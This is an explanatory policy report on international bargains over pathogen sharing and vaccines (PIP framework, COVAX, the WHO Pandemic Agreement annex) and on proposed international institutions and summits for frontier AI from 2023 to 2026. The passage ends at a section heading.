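2. The laboratories study the virus and prepare versions suitable for making vaccine. Under the text that negotiators agreed in April 2011, published by WHO (2011), they supply these to any influenza vaccine manufacturer that asks, without preference.
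3. A recipient outside the network must sign a second contract, with WHO itself. An online register tracks each transfer, and every shipment carries a notice of this obligation, according to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*.
4. Manufacturers that use the network also pay WHO every year. Together they owe half of its running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* gives the yearly total as $28 million, divided among companies according to their nature and capacity.

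A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs has to choose at least two of six promises, which WHO set out in the model contract:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced
- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
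- grant royalty-free licences to those manufacturers or to WHO.

WHO can negotiate each of the two vaccine percentages within a range of 5% to 20%. A company that expects to make 100 million doses could donate 10 million and reserve another 10 million. It could instead reserve 10 million and license its technology, without donating any vaccine. Makers of diagnostic tests choose one promise from a different list, while universities and research institutes only have to consider contributing.

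Fifteen vaccine and antiviral makers, including five multinationals, have signed contracts, as have two makers of diagnostic tests and 76 academic and research institutions. Of those institutions, 29 offered something in return without being required to. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports a total of more than 100 contracts, which secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. It also reports that companies have paid $350 million since the framework began.

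Companies got the viruses free before 2007, so in one sense they now pay for what they already had, but they gained a dependable supply. The framework gives every manufacturer the same access and settles in advance what each one owes, so a company doesn't have to negotiate with each country during an emergency or risk another refusal like Indonesia's. Companies can also advertise their promises to poorer countries. The yearly payment is less than 1% of the industry's influenza vaccine sales, and the expensive promises apply only in a pandemic.

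No influenza pandemic has occurred since 2009, so nobody knows whether companies could keep those promises. A contract binds the company but not the government of the country where its factory is. In 2009, Australia had the vaccine maker CSL meet domestic demand before exporting vaccine to the United States, a close ally that had already placed an order.

A company's obligations under the contracts also begin only when it receives a physical sample. In 2013 researchers, including some at the drug company Novartis, built a vaccine virus against a new bird flu within days from genetic sequences that Chinese scientists had posted online. A company that can work this way may never receive a sample, and so may never incur those obligations.

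### COVAX and the rich countries' spare policy

Gavi, WHO and CEPI, a fund for vaccine development, set up COVAX in 2020 to prevent a repeat of 2009 by buying COVID-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together. They aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for the fifth of each country's population at greatest risk. Donors would pay for the doses for 92 poorer countries, and the other countries would pay for their own.

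COVAX offered rich countries insurance. In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work. Suppose each candidate had a 20% chance, independently of the others. A country with a contract for one vaccine would have a 20% chance of getting a working one, while a pool with contracts for ten would have a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

A rich country could buy this insurance by paying $1.60 a dose in advance and committing to purchase, or $3.10 a dose for the right to refuse particular vaccines.

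But a rich country could also build its own pool. Contracts with seven makers would give it a 79% chance in the same example, and it would not have to share the doses. Britain did both. It paid £71 million for an option on up to 27 million COVAX doses, and by the end of 2020 it had ordered about 350 million directly from seven makers. Canada and the European Union also joined or backed COVAX while signing large contracts of their own. By November 2020, countries with about 14% of the world's people had reserved just over half of all the doses manufacturers had promised.

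About 190 countries and territories took part in COVAX, which on paper made it one of the broadest purchasing schemes ever attempted. Rich governments gave up very little by joining, because the organisers let them keep buying vaccines elsewhere. Yet the restriction COVAX most needed was a limit on these direct purchases, since early supplies were scarce and each order could push COVAX further back in the queue.

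The Indian government also put its own population first. It halted most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, during a severe wave of infections. COVAX had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India for its early doses, and India did not resume supplies to it until November.

| | Doses |
|---|---|
| Original target for the end of 2021 | 2 billion |
| Forecast for the end of 2021, as revised that September | 1.4 billion |
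| Delivered by mid-January 2022 | 1 billion |
| Delivered by the time COVAX closed, at the end of 2023 | Nearly 2 billion |

Many of these doses were surplus donated by rich countries, and they often arrived at short notice or close to expiry. At the end of 2021 only about 9% of people in Africa were fully vaccinated. Some rich members also drew on COVAX's scarce early supply, as the rules allowed. In June 2021 COVAX sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, more than double what it sent to all of Africa that month.

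Gavi credits COVAX with preventing about 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries, an estimate that depends on modelling what would have happened without it. *Pandemic Talks*, an opinion article in Health Policy Watch, says that delayed and unequal access to vaccines may have caused more than a million deaths.

### A fifth of production

On 20 May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to prevent another such failure. Under its central exchange, which Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) calls "a global grand bargain", countries with outbreaks would quickly share samples and genetic sequences and receive vaccines, medicines and technology in return. The agreement extends the idea behind the influenza framework to other dangerous pathogens and to sequences as well as samples ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

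In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its output as it was produced. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its output, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to need.

Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. If all of them had followed this rule and no government had stopped exports, WHO would have received about 2.2 billion doses, more than COVAX's original target. It would also have had a share of the earliest doses instead of waiting for rich countries' surplus.

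Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that the fixed share was one of the developing countries' main requests. They got less on technology transfer, the last dispute negotiators settled. Some governments wanted stronger obligations, but the final text calls for transfers "as mutually agreed", a phrase that a footnote defines as willingly undertaken.

The treaty leaves the most difficult questions to an annex, which has to define a "participating manufacturer" and set both the terms of access and how much companies will pay each year. Under the text in "The World and Japan" Database, governments cannot sign the treaty until WHO's assembly has adopted the annex, and the treaty then needs 60 ratifications to come into force.

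### The unfinished annex

Negotiators missed their first deadline. WHO (2026) announced on 1 May 2026 that they needed more time, and on 22 May the assembly gave them another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) found some convergence that month but no consensus. The latest formal round ended on 13 November, and the new target is May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). As of December 2026, the annex is unfinished and no country has been able to sign the treaty.

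The African countries and the European Union have each proposed a system. Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks*, sets out both.

| | African "federated" model | European "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequences are kept | With the country or a regional centre | On various platforms, including existing databases |
| How a company gets them | It registers, accepts the holder's terms and signs a contract with WHO | It may use other routes, because the system is not exclusive |
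| What a company owes | 10% of products as a donation and 10% at cost | Binding obligations that vary with the type of user and the emergency |

Under the African model, users would run their analysis where the data are stored and take away only the results. European governments and others worry that this would slow research. In response, the African proposal cites a European network for human genetic data, which it says works in a similar way across 22 countries and can answer queries in 5 to 30 minutes. The example is encouraging, but tracking a new virus during an outbreak differs from searching stored human genomes because researchers want to compare all available sequences at once.

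Reports differ on whether the European Union accepts contracts with manufacturers. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) says that the EU opposes the standard contracts that developing countries want and that its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". Buder finds legally binding contracts in both models. Both accounts could be right if the EU accepts contracts for some users but does not want every user to sign one before seeing a sequence. The EU's public statements do not settle the point. Its March statement, *Sixth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026), said it was committed to reaching a conclusion but did not discuss terms.

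Developing countries complain that the obligation to share pathogens is firmer than the obligation to share benefits. In February the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, objected in its *Statement to IGWG5 on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) that the draft then under discussion would oblige governments to share pathogens but would not oblige them to make manufacturers sign contracts. Algeria, speaking for the African countries in November, called access and benefits "two inseparable pillars".

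The drug industry accepts part of the bargain. IFPMA, which represents large research-based companies, had offered to set aside some production before governments wrote the share into the treaty, and its *Statement on PABS Instrument at the sixth resumed meeting* (2026) welcomes the share's inclusion. But IFPMA opposes compulsory payments. Its *Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting* (2026) warns that these would divert money from research and probably reduce company involvement. It also argues that the main obstacles in past emergencies were financing, regulation and delivery, not supply. This fairly describes COVID-19 vaccination in 2022, when many countries had more doses than they could use, but COVAX lacked vaccine in the first half of 2021.

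### Why a company would sign

Suppose a company expects to sell 100 million doses at $10 each and earn $1 billion. If it signs an agreement to give away 10 million of them and sell WHO another 10 million at $3 each, its revenue falls to $830 million. Signing makes commercial sense only if access through WHO is worth more than $170 million to the company. It could be worth that much if the company would otherwise reach the market months late, but almost nothing if the company can download the same sequence from an open database. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's sequence, without needing a sample.

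Knowledge Ecology International, an American campaign group, uses this argument to oppose tying vaccines to pathogen access at all. It proposes that governments let a manufacturer register or sell a pandemic product only if it shows that it has a supply contract with WHO. The company would then be supplying WHO in return for market access, which it cannot get from a database. The plan's weakness is that the governments with the largest markets would have to threaten to keep out vaccines that their own people want.

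*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports a different answer from Pakistan, which spoke for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean members. Pakistan said that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return. IFPMA inadvertently supported this argument in its July statement, when it complained that countries have begun to replace open sharing with restricted use, including during the recent Ebola outbreak. If open databases become less complete, a contract that guarantees access becomes more valuable, though research may slow down in the meantime. Poorer countries have leverage here, but less than Indonesia had in 2007, because one laboratory can undo the restraint of all the others by posting a sequence openly.

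### The American withdrawal from WHO

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO and to stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the country joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the country paid what it owed. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, with about $260 million in US dues unpaid.

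The order accused WHO of mishandling COVID-19, failing to reform and giving in to political pressure from member states. It also called American payments unfairly large. Pharmaceutical Technology lists the same complaints. The order said that China has a much larger population but contributed nearly 90% less than the United States. This is roughly right for total contributions in 2022–23, when China gave about $157 million, but most of the American money was voluntary. China's compulsory dues were about two-thirds of the American amount.

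WHO had already estimated a funding gap of $600 million for 2025, according to Health Policy Watch. In November 2025 it said its workforce would shrink by nearly a quarter by mid-2026. The American departure was not the only cause, since other donors were also cutting aid. The United States lost its vote and its place in the negotiations over the annex, but American companies could still sign contracts with WHO.

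Probably no concession on offer would have prevented the withdrawal. Trump had first tried to leave in 2020. That May, he gave WHO 30 days to commit to major improvements, but announced the end of the relationship 11 days later. President Joe Biden cancelled that withdrawal on his first day in office in January 2021, without asking WHO for new terms. The two presidents made opposite decisions about much the same bargain, which suggests that domestic politics mattered more than the terms.

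At a rally five days after the 2025 order, Trump said that WHO had offered to take the United States back for $39 million a year instead of about $500 million, and that he had refused but might reconsider if WHO cleaned itself up. If this account is accurate, a discount of more than 90% was not enough, even though cost was one of the American complaints. WHO's leaders could not have promised such a discount on dues anyway, because the members set those. The leaders also had no extra votes or veto to offer. A package of lower dues, an American director-general and an independent inquiry into WHO's handling of the pandemic might have worked, but no such package was on offer.

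### Samples by bilateral agreement

The American government still wanted early access to foreign pathogens. In September 2025 it published a global health strategy based on agreements with individual countries, and by the end of the year it had signed them with more than a dozen African governments. Kenya signed first, in December. The United States agreed to provide up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya agreed to raise its own health spending by $850 million.

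The government also sought separate agreements on samples. Drafts that reached the press asked countries to hand over samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens within days, and one draft kept this obligation in place for 25 years. The drafts did not guarantee a share of any vaccine in return. Poor countries had strong reasons to accept, since American money paid for much of their HIV and malaria treatment and they might lose it if they refused. In Gruber's terms, the United States had made staying outside its new arrangement much worse than the old status quo.

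These agreements give the United States another route to samples, so it would have to concede less to return to a common system. They also weaken the African position on the annex, because countries that have promised their pathogens to the United States on separate terms cannot credibly threaten to withhold them until manufacturers sign. But the agreements are at best a partial substitute for a common system, because WHO's influenza network has laboratories in about 130 countries, including China, Russia and others that are unlikely to sign such an agreement with the United States.

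Some countries have also resisted. Kenya's High Court suspended the sharing of health data under the Kenyan agreement within a week of its signing, after a consumer group sued. In February 2026 Zimbabwe turned down an offer worth $367 million over five years. Its government objected that the United States wanted biological samples over a long period without guaranteeing Zimbabwe access to any vaccines or treatments developed from them.

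## Proposals for AI institutions that borrow these bargains, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international institutions for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of the proposals borrow from the nuclear agreements, Intelsat or Gavi. The researchers usually treat the United States as the leading state and China as its main rival.

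Companies train AI systems by processing enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The result is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the system, so leading companies usually keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet. Some proposals deal with systems like today's, and others with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that could do essentially all economically useful work that people can do.

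| Design | Leading state | Rivals | Allies | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared project | Most of the votes, shared costs, secure chip supply | Access and a small stake if they stop their own frontier training | Part ownership and a joint veto on major decisions | Contracts and more money for training |
| Inspection agency | Assurance that others follow safety rules | The same assurance, if admitted | A say in the standards | One set of tests instead of many |
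| Certification | Wider use of safety standards | Market access if they regulate well | Market access if they regulate well | Protection from less careful competitors |
| Chip treaty | Continued control over advanced chips | Chips in return for accepting inspection | A secure supply of chips | Fewer competitors, but fewer buyers for chip makers |
| Partnership like Gavi | Something to offer countries that accept safety rules | Access if they join | Cheaper AI systems | A large customer |
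| Worldwide shareholding | Taxes and the power to regulate | Profits and some votes | Profits and some votes | Capital and protection from nationalisation |

### An American-led project

Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill proposed an "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's 2025 study of the satellite network. A few allies would sign a quick interim agreement and settle the hardest questions later. The United States would gain allied talent and resources, and other countries would be more likely to accept its lead. The allies would gain access to the technology and a say in how the project used it. Hadshar and MacAskill consider Intelsat a promising model if governments build AGI together, but they do not claim that governments should.

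MacAskill set out the details in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. They would agree to stop training frontier systems outside the project. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

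Votes would be proportional to ownership, but only countries could vote. The United States, with 52% of the project, could therefore decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as how the AI should behave and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four of the other eight founders could block one. The two-thirds requirement might not protect them, because the United States could meet it alone if companies and individuals owned more than 22% of the project and their nonvoting shares were left out of the count.

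Countries outside the project could be "in good standing" if they stopped training frontier models. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the 10%, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that didn't stop would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, even though Taiwan has the most important chip manufacturer.

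The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. In return, the companies could no longer train frontier systems for themselves, which would be a major sacrifice for a company that expects to win the race alone.

The United States would share costs, attract researchers who might distrust a purely American project, and get first access to scarce chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or build a rival system. MacAskill admits that many such threats look unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close.

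Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar partnership but prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. That programme places allies in three tiers, based partly on how much they pay. Allies in higher tiers get more technology, better chances to bid for contracts and earlier delivery. Similar tiers for AI would let the United States offer its closest partners better terms than others, though the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

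### Inspections, certificates and chips

Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set safety standards, check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Inspectors could do some of the checking remotely by sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspectors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing, which might ease worries about trade secrets like those Japanese manufacturers had over nuclear inspections.

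Governments would join partly to make sure others were not gaining an advantage by neglecting safety. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of fears of espionage and Chinese objections to American limits on chip exports. It could make the allies' rules more consistent, but it could not tell the United States whether China, its main rival, was being careful.

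Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify countries' regulation of AI, much as the UN's aviation agency checks their oversight of air safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that governments could then refuse AI products from uncertified countries, as they refuse flights from countries without aviation certification. A small exporter would have good reason to comply, but the United States would have less to fear, because a government that banned American systems would deprive its own people and businesses of them.

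Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use a stronger incentive. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that followed the inspection agency's rules, just as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty export nuclear material only under safeguards. Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Many steps in making them each depend on only one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Advanced chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough to escape the rules for long.

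The agreement would let China buy chips that American export controls would otherwise deny it. It would also give China and others more reason to smuggle chips or build their own industry. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" adds a positive incentive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the proposal's three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and withhold essential inputs from countries that stay out.

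Other proposed treaties would limit the computing that a developer could use in training without special oversight. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed limits between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under some proposals, only a joint international laboratory could exceed the limit. All these limits are below the total for GPT-4, released in 2023, which OpenAI trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figures. Companies would therefore have to accept oversight of work they already do, or even hand it over. Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty under which a network of national safety institutes would audit developers above a limit and could pause their work if the risks were unacceptable.

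### Buying AI for poorer countries

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, also suggest a Frontier AI Collaborative modelled on Gavi. It would pool money from governments and development programmes to buy or develop AI for people whom companies serve poorly, for example because a system doesn't work well in their language. Access could also be a reward for countries that regulate AI strictly or agree to limit its military use.

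AI companies already sell in most of the world, so they would have a weaker claim to subsidies than Gavi's vaccine makers had. The Collaborative might pay for sales that the companies would have made anyway. It could avoid some of this waste by paying only for services that the market undersupplies.

A vaccine has one use, but a general-purpose AI system that helps a doctor might also help someone design a weapon. The Collaborative could distribute restricted systems, but these would be less useful to its members. Ho and colleagues add that many countries lack the infrastructure and skills to benefit from access alone.

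### Shares in companies instead of a shared project

In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed open global investment as an alternative to shared projects. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. Even strategic rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% for each country. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

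This arrangement could begin sooner than a new international organisation, because stock markets and property law already exist. The companies would keep control of their work, and the host would keep its tax revenue and its power to block dangerous products.

Bostrom also argues that ownership would be less unequal than in a purely American government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If all Americans owned a project equally and nobody else did, it would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. But both figures are very high, and most people in poor countries could not afford shares.

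A rival that bought shares would profit from American success, but the United States could still refuse to sell it the best systems. Bostrom accepts that shares would not currently persuade a rival to abandon its own programme, though they might make it less eager to race. The United States would therefore give up less under open investment than under MacAskill's plan, but would also secure less restraint in return.

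### How AI differs from satellites, reactors and vaccines

Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and concluded that such comparisons can help even when the technologies differ greatly. A nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI is also instructive. For a participation bargain, the important question is how each difference between the technologies would change the parties' demands.

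AI has much more military value than communication satellites had, because it could improve intelligence, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research. Forethought expects this to make the United States less willing to share, and favours limiting full technical access to a few close allies. Rivals such as China would also have more to fear from being left behind, so they would ask for more before agreeing to stop.

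Private companies also lead AI development and own almost all the chips. The American government had developed much of the satellite technology in the 1960s, but today it would have to persuade or compel its own companies before it could promise their technology to anyone else. Each company has its own alternative to joining a joint project, so it can demand more in return for taking part. This favours designs that leave the companies in charge, such as certification or shareholding.

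AI is also easy to copy. Once a company has trained a system, it can serve another country without training a new one, so sharing access is fairly cheap. Sharing weights is much riskier, because a government that hands them over can't get every copy back. A leading country therefore has reason to offer access that it can cut off, which is worth less to the recipient than the weights would be.

Inspectors can still watch for large training runs, which need conspicuous data centres. But according to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, the computing cost of training a system of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. A run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $10 million four years later, and inspectors who checked only the largest data centres would miss it. The leader's control over chips gives it the most influence over the newest systems, and its influence over each generation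 fades as that generation becomes cheaper to reproduce.

The United States depends on foreign chip suppliers, which strengthens its allies' bargaining position. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that no other company can currently supply. European governments had no comparable advantage when they negotiated over Intelsat. Forethought therefore expects the allies to get better terms and the United States to gain more from an agreement, but warns that stronger partners may hold out for longer.

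The allies could in theory build AI without the United States. Belfield imagines them combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China, which makes a threat to do this hard to believe. The allies would also lose influence if the United States built a complete chip industry of its own or had already bought enough chips to reach AGI.

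Forethought argues that the enormous potential profits could make agreement easier, because even a small share might be worth a lot. This is plausible for allies that mainly want to become richer, but less convincing for the United States and China if each worries more about the other's power than about its own income.

### What a leader could share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things that leading states and companies could share.

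| Option | Examples | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Chips, data, technical training | Countries can develop their own systems | May help competitors or enable dangerous uses |
| Access | Apps, paid connections, models that anyone can download | Countries can use AI without building it | Needs electricity and internet, and providers can often cut it off |
| Proceeds | Cash, dividends, a global fund | Recipients can spend the money on anything | Shareholders and taxpayers may refuse to pay |

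The Windfall Clause is one way to share proceeds. A company promises to give away part of any profits above a very high level, perhaps a noticeable fraction of the world economy. Companies might agree to this while such profits seem remote, but they would have more reason to escape the promise once they were earning them. OpenAI initially limited investors' returns, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the limit to attract more investment.

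Dennis and colleagues identify five difficulties with benefit sharing:

- It may be redundant, because markets may spread AI without help. But cost could still be a barrier. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through a paid connection cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia.
- It may be intractable, because it requires governments or companies to make costly transfers. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.
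- It may increase risks by giving more people dangerous tools, or by adding competitors who cut back on safety tests to keep up.
- Leading states may refuse to share anything they consider strategically important, so sharing would be most contentious when AI mattered most.
- Leading states may use it for coercion. They could restrict trade in a technology and then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions, or threaten to cut off countries that had come to depend on their AI.

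Belfield's chip treaty could become coercive in this way, since many countries could buy the chips through ordinary trade if exporters did not restrict them. Exporters that did restrict them would have what Gruber calls go-it-alone power.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines money and technology for poorer countries with safeguards against the spread of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure and specialised AI for health or farming. These measures could do a lot of good in poor countries, but they would give China little reason to restrain its own programme.

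### Why a rival may ask for power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing gives others access to a technology, its products or its proceeds without much change in who holds power, while power sharing gives them control or capabilities that do change the balance. Money and monitored access to an AI system are usually benefits. Model weights, offensive military technology and a veto over how the leader uses AI are forms of power.

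If the United States asked China to stop developing its most advanced AI systems, China would be giving up a source of military and economic strength for benefits that the United States might later withdraw. Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would be enough, and warns that China might attack American data centres if it feared that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

Under MacAskill's plan, a rival might receive little. The plan would set aside 10% of the project for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get slightly less than 1% of the project. Even if it also bought the whole 23% on sale, it could not block a major decision alone. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the lesson of the Baruch Plan's failure is that rivals will not see such arrangements as fair.

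A real veto might satisfy China, but the United States would give up much more by granting one than by sharing medicine or money. Both countries can gain from a new medicine, while a Chinese veto directly reduces American freedom to act. Generous offers could also encourage other countries to speed up their AI programmes in the hope of being rewarded for stopping.

Sharing technology can even make a race more likely. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which the leader's help gives a weaker competitor a realistic chance of winning, so it enters a race it would otherwise have avoided.

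How much a side must be offered to accept restraint depends heavily on how far apart the two sides are. Invented numbers can illustrate this using the joining condition, s × V + B − C ≥ O. Suppose a joint project is worth a total of 120 to its members because it pools their chips and avoids a dangerous race.

| | Clear leader | Its weaker rival | Each of two near-equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option (O) | 90 | 10 | 45 |
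| Side benefits (B) | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Cost of constraint (C) | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| Lowest acceptable share of the 120 | 73.3% | 12.5% | 46.7% |

The clear leader and its rival together need 85.8% of the joint gain, which leaves 14.2% to bargain over. The leader can keep most of the gain and still offer its rival more than the rival could get alone. Two near-equals together need 93.3%, so they have less room to bargain, and neither can accept a much smaller share than the other. Constraints would also burden them more, because each would give up a real chance of winning and have to let the other inspect its most sensitive work.

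Overconfidence could easily prevent a deal between near-equals. If each side thought it would probably win the race and valued its outside option at 55% of the joint gain, each would demand that share, and no division could satisfy both. If they came to see the race as more dangerous, they would value their outside options less, and agreement would become easier.

### Promises that a leader could later break

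These numbers assume that both sides keep their promises. In the unequal case, the weaker rival needs a payment of at least 15 to make up for its outside option and the cost of joining. The leader can afford up to 32. If the rival thinks its chance of receiving the money is below 15/32, or about 47%, even the leader's best offer is too low.

AI could make such doubts unusually hard to overcome. Justen suggests that a state with a large enough lead might use AI to create new weapons, become vastly richer or protect itself from nuclear attack. It could then break almost any agreement with few consequences. Other states might refuse a deal because they believed this could happen, even if they were wrong. The United States kept its 1964 promise to renegotiate Intelsat, but it still needed other countries in the network then.

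Several remedies could help while the leader still has something to lose. Justen proposes moving in small, reversible steps. China could pause a programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States cheated. This would work for a short pause, but after a few years China might be too far behind for the threat of restarting to matter.

Each side could also deposit something valuable with a neutral party and forfeit it if it broke the agreement. A deposit of money would not deter a country that expected AI to make it enormously rich. Treaties and inspections have a similar weakness, because exposing a broken promise does little good if nobody can punish the state that broke it. A record of keeping smaller promises would make the leader more believable at first, but it is weaker evidence of how the leader would behave with far more power.

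A leader could avoid some of the problem by paying cash in advance, because it can't easily take cash back but can end access to an AI system at any time. But a very large irreversible payment may change the balance of power, so a cautious leader will prefer benefits it can withdraw, which are the ones its rival trusts least.

MacAskill relies more on technical safeguards. The project would put half of its data centres outside the United States and give every founding government access to switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology allowed, it would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Belfield describes a related idea in which chips would start a large training run only after all parties had approved it.

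These safeguards would make it harder for the United States to seize the project, but they have gaps. American forces could take over the data centres in the United States and perhaps disable the switches. American researchers would still know how the system worked and might be able to train another. An ally that depended on the United States for its defence might hesitate to shut anything down. China would not be a founder, so it would have no switch and no part of the weights.

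MacAskill's draft treaty also allows the permanent terms to be settled as late as five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. A similar delay favoured Intelsat's European members, but this one could hurt the United States' allies, because after AGI they might be much weaker and the United States might no longer need their chips.

Countries with nearly equal AI programmes have a simpler form of protection: each can resume its own programme if the other cheats. This works only while neither is far ahead, so the agreement would have to limit both sides' progress and let each check the other's. Governments could arrange this most easily before anyone had a decisive lead, but they may not be willing to make the sacrifices it requires until they believe that AGI is close.

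## What states and companies have gained from AI agreements so far, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have settled for summit declarations, voluntary codes, export deals and talks about warning each other of AI accidents. They have not yet created an AI equivalent of Intelsat or the IAEA. Most of these arrangements depended on the United States, China or a few large companies, and required little of them. The arrangements required more when one side controlled something the other needed, such as the European market or advanced American chips.

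### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It needed the United States there because the leading AI companies were based in that country, and it wanted China there so that the meeting would count as global. Both countries signed a declaration that warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable systems. They gained a say in how other governments described the risks without taking on any obligations.

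| Summit | Governments that signed | Main subject of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Serious risks from frontier AI, and research on them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Thresholds for severe risks, with separate pledges by companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China but not the United States or Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
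| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 90, including the United States and China | Wider access to AI and national sovereignty |

The number of signatories more than tripled as the declarations became less demanding. According to *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), the Paris organisers replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title, and many attendees described the event as closer to a trade show. The New Delhi declaration has no means of tracking whether countries keep their voluntary commitments. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) adds that it falls short on human rights.

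The texts probably grew weaker partly because more countries had to agree to them, and many of the newer signatories cared more about getting AI than about restraining it. But the American government also changed in January 2025, and the new one disliked regulation. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States didn't sign the statement. Britain also refused to sign, but for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the statement didn't adequately address national security and global governance. A weaker text therefore didn't guarantee more support from the leading states.

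The first summit changed how some governments and companies acted. Britain and the United States set up safety institutes, which tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. The companies gave the institutes early access and in return got expert testing and could say that a government body had examined their systems. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names but kept testing models.

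Hickok and colleagues point out that the AI summits have no secretariat and no agenda lasting several years, so each host can drop its predecessor's priorities. Switzerland will hold the next summit in 2027.

### What companies promised

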